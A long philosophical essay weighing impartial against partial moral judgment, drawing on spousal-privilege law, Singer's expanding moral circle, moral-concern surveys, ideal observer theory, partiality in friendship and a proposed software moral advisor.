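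They therefore took the veto away from Otis but left Elizabeth a privilege of her own. A court may neither force a wife to testify against her husband nor prevent her from doing so. (A separate rule, which the decision left alone, protects what the couple tell each other in confidence. The privilege covers only spouses, so it would have been no use to the son of the sheep thief.)

A wife might refuse to testify against her husband simply because she loves him. The judge who upholds her refusal need not love him or think she is right to protect him. He passes Hooker's test because he would do the same for any married witness, and marriage is the distinction the rule makes pivotal.

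The Court justified keeping the privilege by the public's interest in marital harmony, an impartial reason that an impartialist could fully accept. The rule's original basis was less respectable. It came from medieval doctrines that an accused man couldn't testify in his own case and that husband and wife were legally one person, the husband. Justice Stewart, who agreed with the result, remarked that those foundations had disappeared well before 1958, when the Court had rejected the arguments it was now accepting.

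By 1980, American states differed on whether a person could testify against a spouse accused of a crime. In 24 states, the accused could block the testimony or the law barred it altogether. Nine states let the witness decide, and 17 had abolished the spousal privilege in criminal cases. A judge could be perfectly impartial under any of these rules, but she couldn't determine which was best just by being impartial, because that depends on how much a marriage should count against the need for evidence.

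### Taking impartiality home

It may still seem odd for the judge to stop being impartial when she leaves work. In court, she ignores the fact that someone is her neighbour because it has no bearing on what he deserves. The people she passes on her way home matter just as much as the people in her courtroom. Godwin compared the moral agent to a judge for this reason, and Cottingham notes that some utilitarians regard the strictly impartial perspective as the only ethically tenable one.

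Barry complains that consequentialists hold everyone to a judge's standard, but a strict utilitarian can reply that she recommends exactly that. Barry's side also needs a reason why the standard is specific to a judge's job. Cottingham's point about trust provides one, because a judge's evenings and salary are hers to give away but her verdict is not.

Another problem with the argument from consistency is that judges on duty don't weigh everyone equally. Suppose a rich man sues a poor woman who owes him £500. She would get far more good out of the money than he would, and if nobody else were affected, equal weighing would let her keep it. But a judge will order her to pay, because the promise to do equal right to poor and rich forbids favouring her for being poor.

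The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which framing an innocent man would produce the best results overall. Someone who framed him might have counted his interests as much as everyone else's. The man could still complain that nobody had treated him impartially, because he had done nothing to deserve punishment. Utilitarians since Mill have replied that a system of justice does the most good if it punishes only the guilty. They may well be right about nearly all real cases, but then the judge is impartial because she follows the principles of her office, and she would stop being impartial if she started adding up interests herself.

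So a judge who took her courtroom habits home would apply the rules of family life without favouritism. She would give both her sons the same bedtime at the same age, and wouldn't excuse in herself what she blamed in other parents. She would have to spend as much on the neighbours' sons as on her own only if the rules of family life already required it, and partialists and impartialists disagree about whether they do.

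Impartialists can fairly ask whether the rules themselves are any good. Hooker imagines Stephan, who wants everyone to accept a certain code because it will benefit his own group, and who then applies it with complete impartiality. Hooker thinks some rules are so bad that nobody should apply them, and that applying them impartially might be worse than applying them partially. An official who exempts his friends from an unjust expulsion order expels fewer people than one who enforces it impartially. Somebody therefore has to assess the rules, and people who do this disagree about what makes a rule good.

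### Neutral between moral outlooks

Suppose the two families in the medicine case go to court. The stranger's family argues that each child's years count the same, so the dose must go where it does more good. The parent argues that parents owe their own children special care. A judge who would rule the same way if the families changed places is impartial between them as people. But if she rules for the parent because she is a partialist herself, the other family may feel they lost because of her private philosophy.

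Nagel thinks a legitimate political system is one that can be justified to everyone who has to live under it. In *Moral Epistemology*, he suggests that some grounds for moral belief are good enough to guide a person's own conduct but not to justify what officials do in the name of a public with many different convictions. *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (Nagel, 1987) defended this idea under the name "epistemological restraint". He often used the example of religious toleration. A believer may be quite sure of her faith from the inside, but when she looks at it from the outside, as one conviction among many, she can see that it is open to question and that she shouldn't make other people live by it.

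A partialist judge could follow the same advice. She could be certain that parents owe their children more than they owe strangers and still decline to base a verdict on that belief. An impartialist judge would also have to set aside equal weighing.

Joseph Raz objected in 1990, as Barry did later, that it is hard to keep the two points of view apart. If the judge's doubts from the outside are strong enough to keep her belief out of court, it is unclear why they shouldn't also weaken it at home, where she might have to wonder whether she owes her own son anything special. If her grounds for the belief are strong enough to survive those doubts, she seems to be ignoring in court something she has good reason to think true. Nagel himself had expressed doubts about his argument by 1991. Raz preferred to start from values he took to be true, personal autonomy above all. According to *Toleration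 and the character of pluralism*, this approach uses such values to justify political principles, whatever one can expect of the people to whom the justification is given.

The law of disqualification partly answers Raz. Both the U.S. statute and the Bangalore Principles require a judge to withdraw if she has personal knowledge of disputed facts. A judge who saw the car go through the red light may be certain of what she saw, but she still shouldn't decide the case on it, because the parties have had no chance to test her memory. A judge can therefore keep a belief out of court without becoming any less sure of it.

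But moral convictions are not much like eyewitness memories. The parent's lawyer can state the case for partiality in open court, and the other side can answer it. And while a judge who saw the accident can be replaced by a colleague who didn't, no colleague could decide who *ought* to get the dose without some view about what parents owe their children.

A judge also cannot become neutral by pretending not to know who is whose child, because that removes the one fact on which the parent's argument depends. Nagel similarly argued against Rawls in 1973 that keeping the choosers ignorant of their own ideas of a good life favoured people whose ideal is to pursue their own path.

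### Who may decide about the dose

If the court has to say who ought to get the dose, it has to take a side. It accepts equal weighing if it awards the dose to the stranger's child because 8 healthy years are more than 5. If it says that the parent does right to keep the dose, it rejects equal weighing as a guide to the parent's decision, although it leaves open whether the permission has an impartial justification, as Hooker believes, or needs none. Tossing a coin would satisfy neither side, because it produces an average of 6.5 healthy years, which the impartialist considers worse than 8, and gives the parent's tie to the child no weight. Someone like Taurek might approve of the toss, but he would be relying on a third moral view.

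The court can avoid all this if it only has to say who may decide. If the parent owns the dose, the judge can rule that the choice is the parent's. A partialist can accept the ruling because it lets parents look after their children. A utilitarian can accept it too, since few people would keep medicine at home if a court could take it whenever someone else would gain more. She can still tell the parent it was wrong to keep the dose without contradicting the judge, because people often have a legal right to do things they ought not to do.

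In the case of the hospital's dose, the judge would rule that the pharmacist must hand the decision to a colleague with no child on the ward. That ruling doesn't depend on how much the pharmacist owes her child, either.

This kind of neutrality has limits. The ruling about ownership will greatly affect the stranger's child, since most parents would keep the dose. It also won't satisfy anyone who thinks nobody should own scarce medicine. The judge has avoided one moral dispute by relying on an answer to another, which is reasonable as long as the two families accept that answer.

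The Supreme Court did much the same in *Trammel*. It had to disagree with people who, like Bentham, saw no good reason for the privilege, and with Otis, who wanted to keep his veto. But it didn't have to decide whether a good wife would have testified. It ruled that the choice was Elizabeth's, and she had already chosen to testify.

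## Whether the expanding moral circle shows that impartiality is progress

The rule that the Supreme Court narrowed in *Trammel* came partly from the doctrine that a wife had no legal existence apart from her husband. Hardly anyone would defend that doctrine now, and many people see its disappearance as part of a longer history in which one group after another came to count. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky described moral concern as a circle that takes in first the family, then a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. Impartialists can turn this history into an argument:

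1. Moral concern has widened from kin to the nation, to humanity and, to some extent, to animals.
2. The widening was moral progress.
3. Impartial reasoning brought it about.
4. So people judge better the more impartial they are, and a judge who weighs everyone equally judges best.

The argument is attractive because it starts from changes that partialists also welcome.

### The escalator of reason

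Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives the best-known version. He thinks evolution had inclined our ancestors to help their relatives and return favours before they could talk. Once they could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. If a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but won't let anyone take hers, they will want to know why, and "because it benefits me" won't satisfy them. She might say that she deserves more because she is a great warrior, but then she has to accept that other great warriors deserve more too, and that she will deserve less when she grows weak.

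Singer compares reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. People who cut notches in sticks to keep count didn't know this would lead to square roots. Similarly, someone who admits that her interests matter no more than those of other people in her society may start to wonder why her society matters more than others. She has already given up "because it's mine" as a reason to favor her own interests, so she can't use it to favor her own society. Singer thinks the same reasoning leads to equal concern for all human beings, and then for every creature that can feel pleasure or pain. He stops there because imagining oneself in the position of a tree or a mountain "yields a perfect blank".

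Moral concern has widened greatly since ancient Greece. Singer quotes a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BCE that praises Pythion of Megara for killing seven men and for having brought sorrow to no one on earth, so the men he killed and those who mourned them apparently didn't count. Plato's proposal that Greeks should stop enslaving other Greeks was an advance on this attitude.

But Singer's own account of the first step creates a problem for the later ones. He says that a villager may still have special obligations to her kin, as long as she accepts that other people's obligations to *their* kin are just as important. If the next step works the same way, she may favour her own society as long as she accepts that foreigners may favour theirs. She must now accept that the deaths of foreigners are a cause for sorrow, but she still doesn't have equal concern for everyone.

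In 1981 Singer thought he could close this gap by elimination. Any rival principle, he argued, was either a means of promoting everyone's interests, a mere preference to weigh alongside other preferences, or a claim about mysterious moral facts, which left only equal consideration of interests. He withdrew this argument in a 2011 afterword because it relied on a moral claim of its own. Saying that my interests are one set among many is a description, but saying that they are *no more important* than other people's is a moral claim, and it can't be true if there are no moral truths. By then he was more open to the idea that Sidgwick's axioms are objectively true, which would support the claim of equal importance. But the impartialist would then need the axiom before starting up what Singer calls the escalator of reason.

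### Who counts, and how much

Slave owners could sell a child away from its parents. When slavery ended, freed parents gained, among other things, the right to raise their own children. Abolitionists didn't ask them to care equally about all children. Women who won the vote were likewise free to use it to benefit their own families.

One of Singer's own examples has the same feature. France used to confiscate the property of a German who died owning land there. The revolutionary National Assembly ended this practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the reform to countries that gave the French the same rights, and France dropped that restriction in 1819. Singer rightly sees this as a victory of reason over group loyalty. But the reform let the German leave his property to his heirs, often his own children, and so allowed foreigners the same partiality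 that the French already showed.

Whether someone's interests count at all is a different question from how much they count. In the medicine case, suppose a parent gives their own child's years a weight of 2 and a stranger's child's years a weight of 0. This parent would keep a dose that gives their own child 5 more years, even if it would give the stranger's child 80. If the weight on the stranger's child's years rises to 1, the parent will give the dose away whenever that child would gain more than 10 years. That is a great moral improvement, even though the parent still counts their own child's years double.

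An impartialist can reply that the parent has moved towards equal weighing, and ask why they should stop halfway. But the impartialist needs a reason to think that the last step would also be an improvement, since a change can help only up to a point. Extra meals, for example, make a starving person healthier only until they are well fed.

It also isn't clear that history has been moving towards that step. A Roman father could legally abandon a newborn, while modern states prosecute parents who neglect their children. Modern states also try to stop officials from giving jobs to their relatives. People now expect more of parents and less favouritism from officials. A moderate partialist would welcome both changes, and so would Hooker.

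In *Outsiders*, Singer makes a different argument from past mistakes. Thinkers in many periods found it obvious that people have special obligations to others of their own race or religion, and few ethicists now agree with them. Since the strength of those intuitions didn't justify racial favouritism, Singer concludes that strong intuitions can't justify favouring fellow citizens either. This is a good argument against relying on strong feelings alone. But partialists such as Scheffler and Kolodny have tried to explain which relationships matter, and Singer's argument doesn't show that their explanations fail.

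### What surveys of the circle measure

Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how far people's concern extends. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Expansiveness*, introduced a scale on which people place 30 entities, such as relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals, plants and parts of the natural environment, in one of four zones. Each entity scores from 3 in the inner circle of concern to 0 outside the moral boundary, so totals range from 0 to 90. Across six studies, people with higher totals said they were more willing to make sacrifices for others, including outsiders and animals, and they volunteered more.

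The scale mostly measures which entities a person thinks deserve moral concern. Someone can put all 30 in the inner circle and score 90, and a woman who puts both her daughter and a refugee there might still rescue her daughter first.

In one task in *Ideological Differences in the Expanse of the Moral Circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), participants divided a fixed total of 100 units of moral concern among 16 groups, which ranged from their immediate family to everything in existence. Liberals tended to give more to the wider groups, and conservatives more to the narrower ones.

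Someone who divides the units evenly among the groups still weighs relatives far more heavily than strangers. An even division gives each group about 6 units. If someone with five close relatives counted all eight billion people equally, she would give her family less than a millionth of a unit. Almost nobody who fills in such a form can be weighing individuals equally, however liberal they are. The fixed number of units also implies that concern for a stranger must reduce concern for one's family, which may be true of money but is less obviously true of concern.

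Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden came closer to measuring equal weighing. For *Universalism* (2025), they asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical sums of money between a member of one of their own groups and someone outside it. They defined universalism as the extent to which people treat the two alike, and found large differences in it between and within countries.

If the two recipients are equally well off, an equal weigher will divide the money evenly. An uneven division gives a rough idea of someone's extra weight. Suppose each doubling of a gift is worth the same amount to the person who receives it. Then someone who gives the member of their own group a weight of *w*, and the outsider a weight of 1, will give the former a share of

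*w* / (*w* + 1)

A weight of 1.6 gives a share of about 62 percent. The figure depends on an assumption about the value of money, and people may be more generous with imaginary money than with their own.

All three studies record what people value. They can't show that a person who scores 80 on Crimston's scale is morally wiser than one who scores 50, since that depends on whether the extra entities the higher scorer cares about deserve that concern.

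### Circles that have shrunk

These questionnaires leave out some of the entities that used to matter most to people. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Narrowing Circle* points out that gods, spirits and sacred places were once a huge part of the moral circle, and that modern ethics has excluded almost all of them. People used to feed gods, give them treasure, and tend their ancestors' graves more carefully than most people do now. Branwen complains that historians call it progress when the circle widens, but when it narrows, they define whatever was excluded as not real.

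The gods are the easier case to answer. People who stop believing in Apollo don't stop caring about him in the way they might stop caring about foreigners. C. S. Lewis similarly argued that it is no moral advance to stop executing witches if one has merely stopped believing in them. But this defence also makes some of the famous expansions weaker evidence of moral progress, because they too depended on changes in factual belief. Many people who denied women the vote thought that women couldn't reason about politics.

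The dead are a harder case. Everybody agrees that great-grandparents existed and had wishes about their graves, so neglecting those wishes looks more like a change in values. One could defend the neglect by saying that the dead no longer have interests, but many societies would have rejected that philosophical claim. Abortion raises the same difficulty. Someone who thinks a fetus has full moral standing will see legalising abortion as a terrible contraction of the circle, while someone who thinks it has none will see a gain for women with no offsetting loss.

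A wider circle is therefore not always a better one. Singer agrees, since he would not include mountains in it. We need a view about which beings matter before we can tell whether a change to the circle is progress, so the history of the circle can't establish that view.

### The trend as evidence of moral truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) defends moral realism and thinks history can support a moral view. He argues that humanity has become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. By liberalism he means recognising that persons are morally equal, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion.

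His evidence includes the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also notes that there were no democracies by modern standards in 1800, that about half of all countries are democratic now, and that every country has outlawed slavery. Leaders who conquered their neighbours once earned the title "the Great", but today they would more likely be called criminals.

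Huemer doubts that anyone can explain all these changes without moral truth. Genes don't change fast enough, and American racists didn't start having fewer children in the 1960s. Culture did change, but that change is what needs explaining. Each reform could have had a separate cause, such as industry for the end of slavery and something else for women's suffrage, but then it would be a coincidence that all the changes fit a single moral outlook.

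He thinks most people can't see far beyond their society's norms, but that a few in each generation see slightly further. These reformers often win because they tend to be less biased than their opponents and to have influential jobs, and the next generation starts from where they stopped. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but wouldn't extend it to atheists, because he thought oaths couldn't bind them. Once toleration of other religions was normal, it was easier to see that atheists deserved it too.

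This is a plausible account of how reform often happens, but liberalism as Huemer defines it doesn't require equal weighing, and Cottingham could accept every part of it. However, Huemer also lists the idea that "one's own offspring are more important than other people" among beliefs that look like products of evolutionary bias, and he treats favouring compatriots as a remnant of cultural bias. If he is right, future reformers might recognise parental partiality as a bias, as earlier reformers did with racism.

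The parent in the medicine case need only believe that their child has a special claim on *them*, which isn't the belief on Huemer's list. Evolution could explain that belief too. Singer uses such explanations, but warns that they could discredit all our ethical principles at once. He adds that equal concern for everyone is hard to explain by natural selection, which doesn't favour love of mankind in general. This gives equal weighing an advantage. But an evolutionary explanation of a belief shows at most that we shouldn't trust it merely because it seems obvious, not that it is false.

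Huemer also says it is difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved in the illiberal direction. Attitudes to family ties have at least moved back and forth. Many kibbutzim, the collective communities of Israel, used to have children sleep in communal houses, away from their parents. By the late 1990s they had given this up and the children slept at home. If the direction in which societies settle is evidence of what is right, this is a little evidence for the parents. (An impartialist can say that it shows only how strong parental feeling is. But then a realist needs some way to tell when a change of mind shows insight and when it shows only strong feeling.)

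### Fear, safety and people one knows

Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, offer a single cause that could explain many of the changes Huemer describes. They argue that hostility to outsiders is a flexible response that develops if people detect signs of threat from other groups while growing up. Some water fleas similarly grow defensive spines only where the water carries chemical traces of predators. For humans, the signs include violence, disease, competition for resources and what other people say about outsiders. On their account, people can develop a more inclusive morality where life is safer.

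If Buchanan and Powell are right, falling danger could have softened attitudes to foreigners, minorities and criminals at the same time, without any coincidence. Huemer considers a related hypothesis, that some genes make people liberal when they are prosperous and secure. He objects that aristocrats were secure and illiberal, and that people haven't lived in rich societies long enough to evolve such genes. His point about time has much less force against Buchanan and Powell, because prehistoric people would have met both dangerous and harmless neighbours. The aristocrats were comfortable, but many lived with a constant risk of war or revolt.

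Kumar and Campbell (2022), in *A Better Ape*, give reasoning a larger role, but they think moral change comes from emotions, norms, reasoning and institutions acting on one another. The growing acceptance of gay people illustrates this. As more gay people came out, others discovered that they had gay friends and relatives, and found it harder to condemn them while treating everyone else decently.

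That is partly a matter of consistency, which Singer would welcome. But a father who changes his mind about homosexuality because his son is gay starts from love for his son, not impartial concern, and then perhaps realises that other people's sons deserve the same respect. Partiality can therefore widen the circle too. An impartialist can fairly answer that love only made the father pay attention, and that he needed impartial reasoning to go beyond his own family.

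Singer treats reasoning as only one cause of the expanding moral circle. He accepts an earlier suggestion by the Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck that sympathy widened because communities grew, and thinks the two explanations are compatible. He also relies on Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American racism, which argued that public discussion put pressure on local prejudices because people kept appealing to values that everyone shared. That process requires reasoning, but also people who can travel, read and argue in public.

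None of these explanations settles whether the new attitudes are right. A realist can say that fear distorts judgment, so people see moral truths more clearly once they feel safe, but someone else could say that safety makes people complacent about real dangers. To choose between these views, we would have to examine whether particular beliefs about outsiders are justified.

Which explanation we accept affects what we should expect. Buchanan and Powell write in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that the trend towards inclusion is fairly recent and isn't inevitable "or perhaps even probable". Leaders who persuade people that outsiders are dangerous can bring the old hostility back. If moral progress worked like an escalator, inclusion would keep growing even when people were frightened.

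### Members of our own species

Animals are the hardest case for this argument. Huemer defines liberalism in terms of persons, and Singer wrote in 1981 that the extension of the circle to animals was "only just getting under way". Many people who oppose cruelty to animals still eat them. So an impartialist can't present equal concern for animals as progress that everyone already recognises, as they can with the abolition of slavery.

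Suppose someone has one dose of a painkiller, and a stranger's baby and a stray dog are in equally intense pain that will last equally long. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration, the dog's pain counts as much as the baby's, even though he thinks human and animal lives can differ in value because people have plans and other interests that animals lack. Singer could still give the drug to the baby if her parents were suffering too, but most people would give it to her whether or not they were.

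Bernard Williams defended this preference in "The Human Prejudice", published after his death. He denied that it is like racism. Racists rarely treat "he's white" as a sufficient reason, and usually claim, falsely, that other races are stupid or dangerous. But people openly offer "she's a human being" as a reason, and others understand it. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which human beings are either important or unimportant. He imagined well-informed and benevolent aliens with a plan for humanity that human beings would want to resist. He thought the right question for anyone who sided with the aliens would be "Which side are you on?"

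Singer has replied that people ask the same question in wars and racial conflicts, where it mostly makes critics look like traitors. This is a fair reply, and Williams's claim about racists is also too generous, since some are content to say that they favour their own kind. The alien example doesn't show that species is what matters either. People may resist the aliens because they want to run their own lives, and we would probably sympathise with Martians who resisted the same plan.

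Scanlon's defence is more limited. On his theory, we owe justification to beings who can assess reasons. An animal's pain still gives us a reason to relieve it, but animals don't have the same standing to demand a justification from us. Some severely disabled people will never be able to assess reasons either. Scanlon includes them because they are born to human beings, and he denies that giving weight to this relation is prejudice. Singer would ask why birth into a species should matter when birth into a race doesn't, and Scanlon doesn't have a very satisfying answer. Still, most people would find it harder to give up the equal standing of disabled people than to accept an incomplete explanation of it.

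Partialists about family and friends don't have to agree with Williams or Scanlon. If Kolodny is right that special reasons come from a shared history, sharing a species may count for very little. Someone who has looked after her dog for ten years has a long history with him and none with a stranger's baby. If both were in pain and she had only one dose of painkiller, a theory based only on relationships would seem to favour the dog.

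## Whether a judge without attachments can understand relationships

A woman who has looked after her dog for ten years knows what he means to her. A judge who had never cared about any animal or person would have to work out how much those years should count without having felt such an attachment. No human judge is quite in this position, since everyone has had someone to look after them. But philosophers have imagined a judge with no ties to anyone, and some have thought her reactions would determine what is right.

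### Firth's observer and Smith's spectator

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists six features of this observer. She is omniscient about non-ethical facts. Firth couldn't include ethical facts without assuming what he wanted to define. She is also "omnipercipient", meaning she can imagine all these facts and use them at the same time. She is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal person. In the medicine case, neither child would be hers, and she would know exactly how each would spend the extra years and could picture both families' lives at once.

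The philosopher Jason Kawall explains that in ideal observer theories such as Firth's, an act is right *because* the observer would approve of it, and not the other way around. A critic who thinks she would misjudge friendships must therefore argue that Firth described the wrong observer, not that she makes mistakes.

Whether Firth's ideal observer has any emotions depends on how one reads him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling her "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all", but he may have meant to exclude only emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy and personal hatred. The milder reading fits better with his theory, in which she must approve of things.

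*Sentiments and Spectators* (2014) holds Firth largely responsible for the idea that Adam Smith's impartial spectator is an ideal observer. If he is one, he is much more human than Firth's. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe describes how Smith thought people come to imagine this spectator. We put ourselves in other people's situations and approve of their feelings when ours match. They judge us too, and we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. Then we notice that some of them have something to gain or don't know the facts. Because we want to *deserve* praise and not just receive it, we start to imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no stake in the matter.

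Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), says that only the impartial spectator, the "judge within", lets us see what concerns us "in its proper shape and dimensions". He imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man is sorry but sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith thought this horror came from the spectator rather than from benevolence.

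Smith's spectator has no special connection with a father or his son, but he expects the father to care more about his own son than about other people's. AdamSmithWorks' *Father's Day Advice from Adam Smith* quotes Smith's remark that a man who felt no more for his own son's death than for the death of another man's son would seem "neither a good son nor a good father".

Smith's spectator has some attachments, because we build him from our experience of living with others, but he has none to the people in the case. Most doubts about detached judgment are more serious for a judge who has never been attached to anyone.

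### Whether she would care

Richard Brandt and Margaret Urban Walker both doubted that anyone should trust a judge as detached as Firth's. Without interests or emotions, such a judge might not care about morality at all. She could know everything about a child's pain and be indifferent to it.

Firth's defenders can point out that he wanted the judge to have no *particular* interests. She may still wish that nobody should suffer, because that wish isn't aimed at anyone in particular. His defenders could also add compassion to her description. According to the encyclopedia, additions like this can make her useless. If we say that she is very wise, we need to be wise ourselves to know what she would approve of, and if we say that she always judges properly, our definition is circular.

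Compassion is a safer addition, since we can describe it without first saying what is right. But an observer who feels only equal compassion for everybody will want the dose to go to the child who would gain 8 years. Her approval would not be evidence for equal weighing, because we built equal weighing into her. If we gave her the feelings of Smith's spectator instead, she would be more likely to approve of the parent who keeps the dose.

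The encyclopedia raises a related puzzle about whether she should be loyal to her country. If she is, it is unclear why foreigners should follow her example, and if she is above loyalty, it is unclear why anyone should. I think the second half has an answer, because she doesn't have to be an example. Someone who plays no instrument can still think violinists ought to practise, and an observer with no country could approve of loyalty in people who have one.

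### Seeing from everywhere

Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that nobody can judge from a completely impersonal point of view, because everyone judges from some place in society. Like Benhabib, she suspected that people who claim to do so have mistaken their own outlook for everybody's. Walker worried that an observer who really was detached from every human situation would be too remote from people's lives for her judgments to matter to them.

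Amartya Sen's distinction between closed and open impartiality helps with Young's objection. Under closed impartiality, only the views of a group's own members count, as when Rawls imagines the members of one society choosing its principles, while under open impartiality the views of outsiders count too. Sen took the idea from Smith, who pointed out that the Athenians allowed parents to abandon newborn babies and even Plato and Aristotle saw little wrong with it. A scrupulously fair panel of Athenians might have approved the practice unanimously.

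Ben-Moshe makes a similar point about slaveholders. A spectator who fairly applies the standards of a slaveholding society will consider "all concerned", but he may take this to mean only the slaveholders. He becomes impartial about the society only when he counts everyone.

On Sen's view, a judge has to listen to people with other points of view and change her mind if her reasons don't survive their objections, but she doesn't have to hold every point of view at once herself. This won't always leave her with one answer. Sen imagines three children who want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. He thinks there is an impartial argument for each child's claim, and that none of these arguments is foolish.

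Outsiders also get relationships wrong. Smith noted that manners admired in Russia would have seemed barbarous at the French court, and he thought each nation's manners mostly suited its situation. A visitor who sees a grown son hand his wages to his mother may think she is exploiting him, when she is saving for his wedding. Open impartiality therefore has to let the visitor and the family correct each other.

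Marilyn Friedman raised a different difficulty in *The Impracticality of Impartiality* (1989). Even if a judge could take up everyone's standpoint, she would have no way to check that she had succeeded. Suppose she imagines being the stranger's child and says she would still let the parent keep the dose. She may have imagined it fully, or she may be a mother whose own sympathies decided her answer. A second attempt would be open to the same doubt.

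Friedman recommended looking for particular biases and removing them, which seems the right response. A judge can swap the two families and see whether her verdict changes, or ask a colleague who has no children. Finding nothing wouldn't prove that she is impartial, because she may still be biased in some way that nobody has thought of.

### Knowing a bond from inside

A partialist might say that this advice about standpoints misses the main problem. Some things may be knowable only through experience, and the worth of a close relationship could be one of them. Parents often say they had no idea what having a child would be like.

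Firth's observer is supposed to know every non-ethical fact, which presumably includes what it is like to love a child. But it isn't clear that she could know this and remain dispassionate. If she imagines a father's love for his son vividly enough, she will be moved on behalf of that one boy while she imagines it. She would then have to set the feeling aside before judging, and a partialist will ask why she should trust her later judgment over what she saw while she felt it.

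Smith thought imagination could help people understand much of what others feel. Ben-Moshe distinguishes imagining *myself* in your situation from imagining being *you* in your situation. Smith's example of the second is a man who grieves with a friend whose only son has died. The man considers what he would suffer if he really were his friend, rather than what he would suffer if he had a son who died. Smith added that a man may sympathise with a woman in childbirth, though he can't imagine going through it as himself.

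People often judge relationships they have never had. Judges without children decide custody cases by listening to parents, teachers and sometimes the child. A man with no brothers can see that it was cruel of a friend to miss his own brother's funeral. These people rely on testimony and also draw on relationships they have had, as the man with no brothers draws on friendships he has had.

A judge who had never had a tie to anyone would have only other people's testimony about relationships, though she might still learn a good deal from it. Someone blind from birth can learn from others that orange is closer to red than to blue, and can use this knowledge correctly. In the same way, the judge could learn that friends expect to hear bad news in person, and that a late apology is usually better than none. If Scheffler is right, however, part of valuing a friend is *seeing* his needs as reasons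 to act. The judge would know that people see such reasons, but she would have to take their word for it because she would never have seen one herself.

What people say about their own relationships isn't always reliable. Lucy, whose partner is verbally abusive, may sincerely say that nobody outside the relationship could understand how much it is worth. She knows what the relationship feels like, but her friends are probably better judges of whether she should stay. So even if being in a relationship teaches people something they can't learn otherwise, it can also make them miss things.

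### What friends believe about each other

Two philosophers have argued that this kind of distortion is part of being a good friend. In *Friendship and Belief* (2004), Simon Keller imagines that Eric is about to hear his friend Rebecca read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually mediocre. A stranger would expect her poems to be mediocre too. Keller thinks a good friend would be inclined to believe they will be good, even though he has no more evidence than the stranger.

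Sarah Stroud's *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006) considers how people respond when they hear that a friend has behaved badly. They will probably question the story harder than they would if it were about somebody else, look for a kinder explanation, and draw less damning conclusions about the friend's character. Stroud thinks that friendship requires something like this, and that the requirement can conflict with ordinary standards for forming beliefs.

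A friend who doubts an accusation may know more than a stranger does, which is different from being biased. Suppose a colleague accuses Sam of stealing, and the accusation is nine times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A stranger who starts with a 10 percent chance that Sam is a thief has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by nine gives even odds, so the stranger should now think there is a 50 percent chance. Sam's friend has seen him return lost wallets, so she starts at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. After the accusation, her odds are 9 to 49, or about 16 percent.

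None of that difference is bias. But if she also decides, because Sam is her friend, that the colleague's word is worth a factor of only three, her estimate will fall to about 6 percent. Stroud and Keller are interested in this further drop. A judge with no attachment to Sam won't lower her estimate for that reason, but she also won't know what the friend knows unless somebody tells her about the wallets.

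It isn't obvious that friendship requires biased beliefs. Eric could turn up, sit at the front and hope that Rebecca's poems are good without expecting them to be. Rebecca might even prefer a friend whose praise depended on how good the poems were. But people do believe the best of their friends, whether or not they should, and a judge has to allow for it. Courts let a mother testify that her son was at home all evening, and they consider her relationship to him when weighing what she says.

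If Keller and Stroud are right, a detached judge also has something to learn. She might simply call Sam's friend gullible. The friend would then be open to criticism as a reasoner for what she did, even though Sam could reasonably have complained if she hadn't done it.

### An observer made of software

An early objection to Firth was that nobody could be his ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest building an approximation. Their artificial moral advisor would be a program that gathers facts about a choice, compares the options with moral criteria the user supplies, and recommends the one that fits best. For instance, it could find a restaurant for someone who cares about animal welfare. For users who can't state their principles, it could ask about particular cases and infer rules from the answers.

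The advisor would be dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer. But it would be disinterested only until its user instructed it otherwise, because its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". It would tell a parent who gave their own child's years double weight to keep the dose, but it would have no view of its own about how much a parent's tie to a child matters, so its users would have to know that already.

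The program might still change its users' minds. Giubilini and Savulescu expect that a utilitarian whom it advises to give away most of their income will often reconsider either keeping the money or being a utilitarian. They also want experts to install "moral filters" that prevent the program from ever advising anyone to kill or steal. They admit that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is right. Heinz's may be one such case, since his wife will die without the druggist's medicine.

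They respond to the objection that this leaves out emotion by arguing that emotions do two useful jobs badly. Emotions substitute for calculations we have no time to make, and they draw our attention to morally relevant features of a situation. They argue that a program could do both jobs better, though people would still need emotions to endorse its advice and act on it. This is plausible for disgust, which is often a poor guide to whether anyone is being harmed. It is less plausible for a father's love, which doesn't seem to substitute for a calculation. A father with time to work everything out would still love his daughter, and on most partialist views he would still owe her special care.

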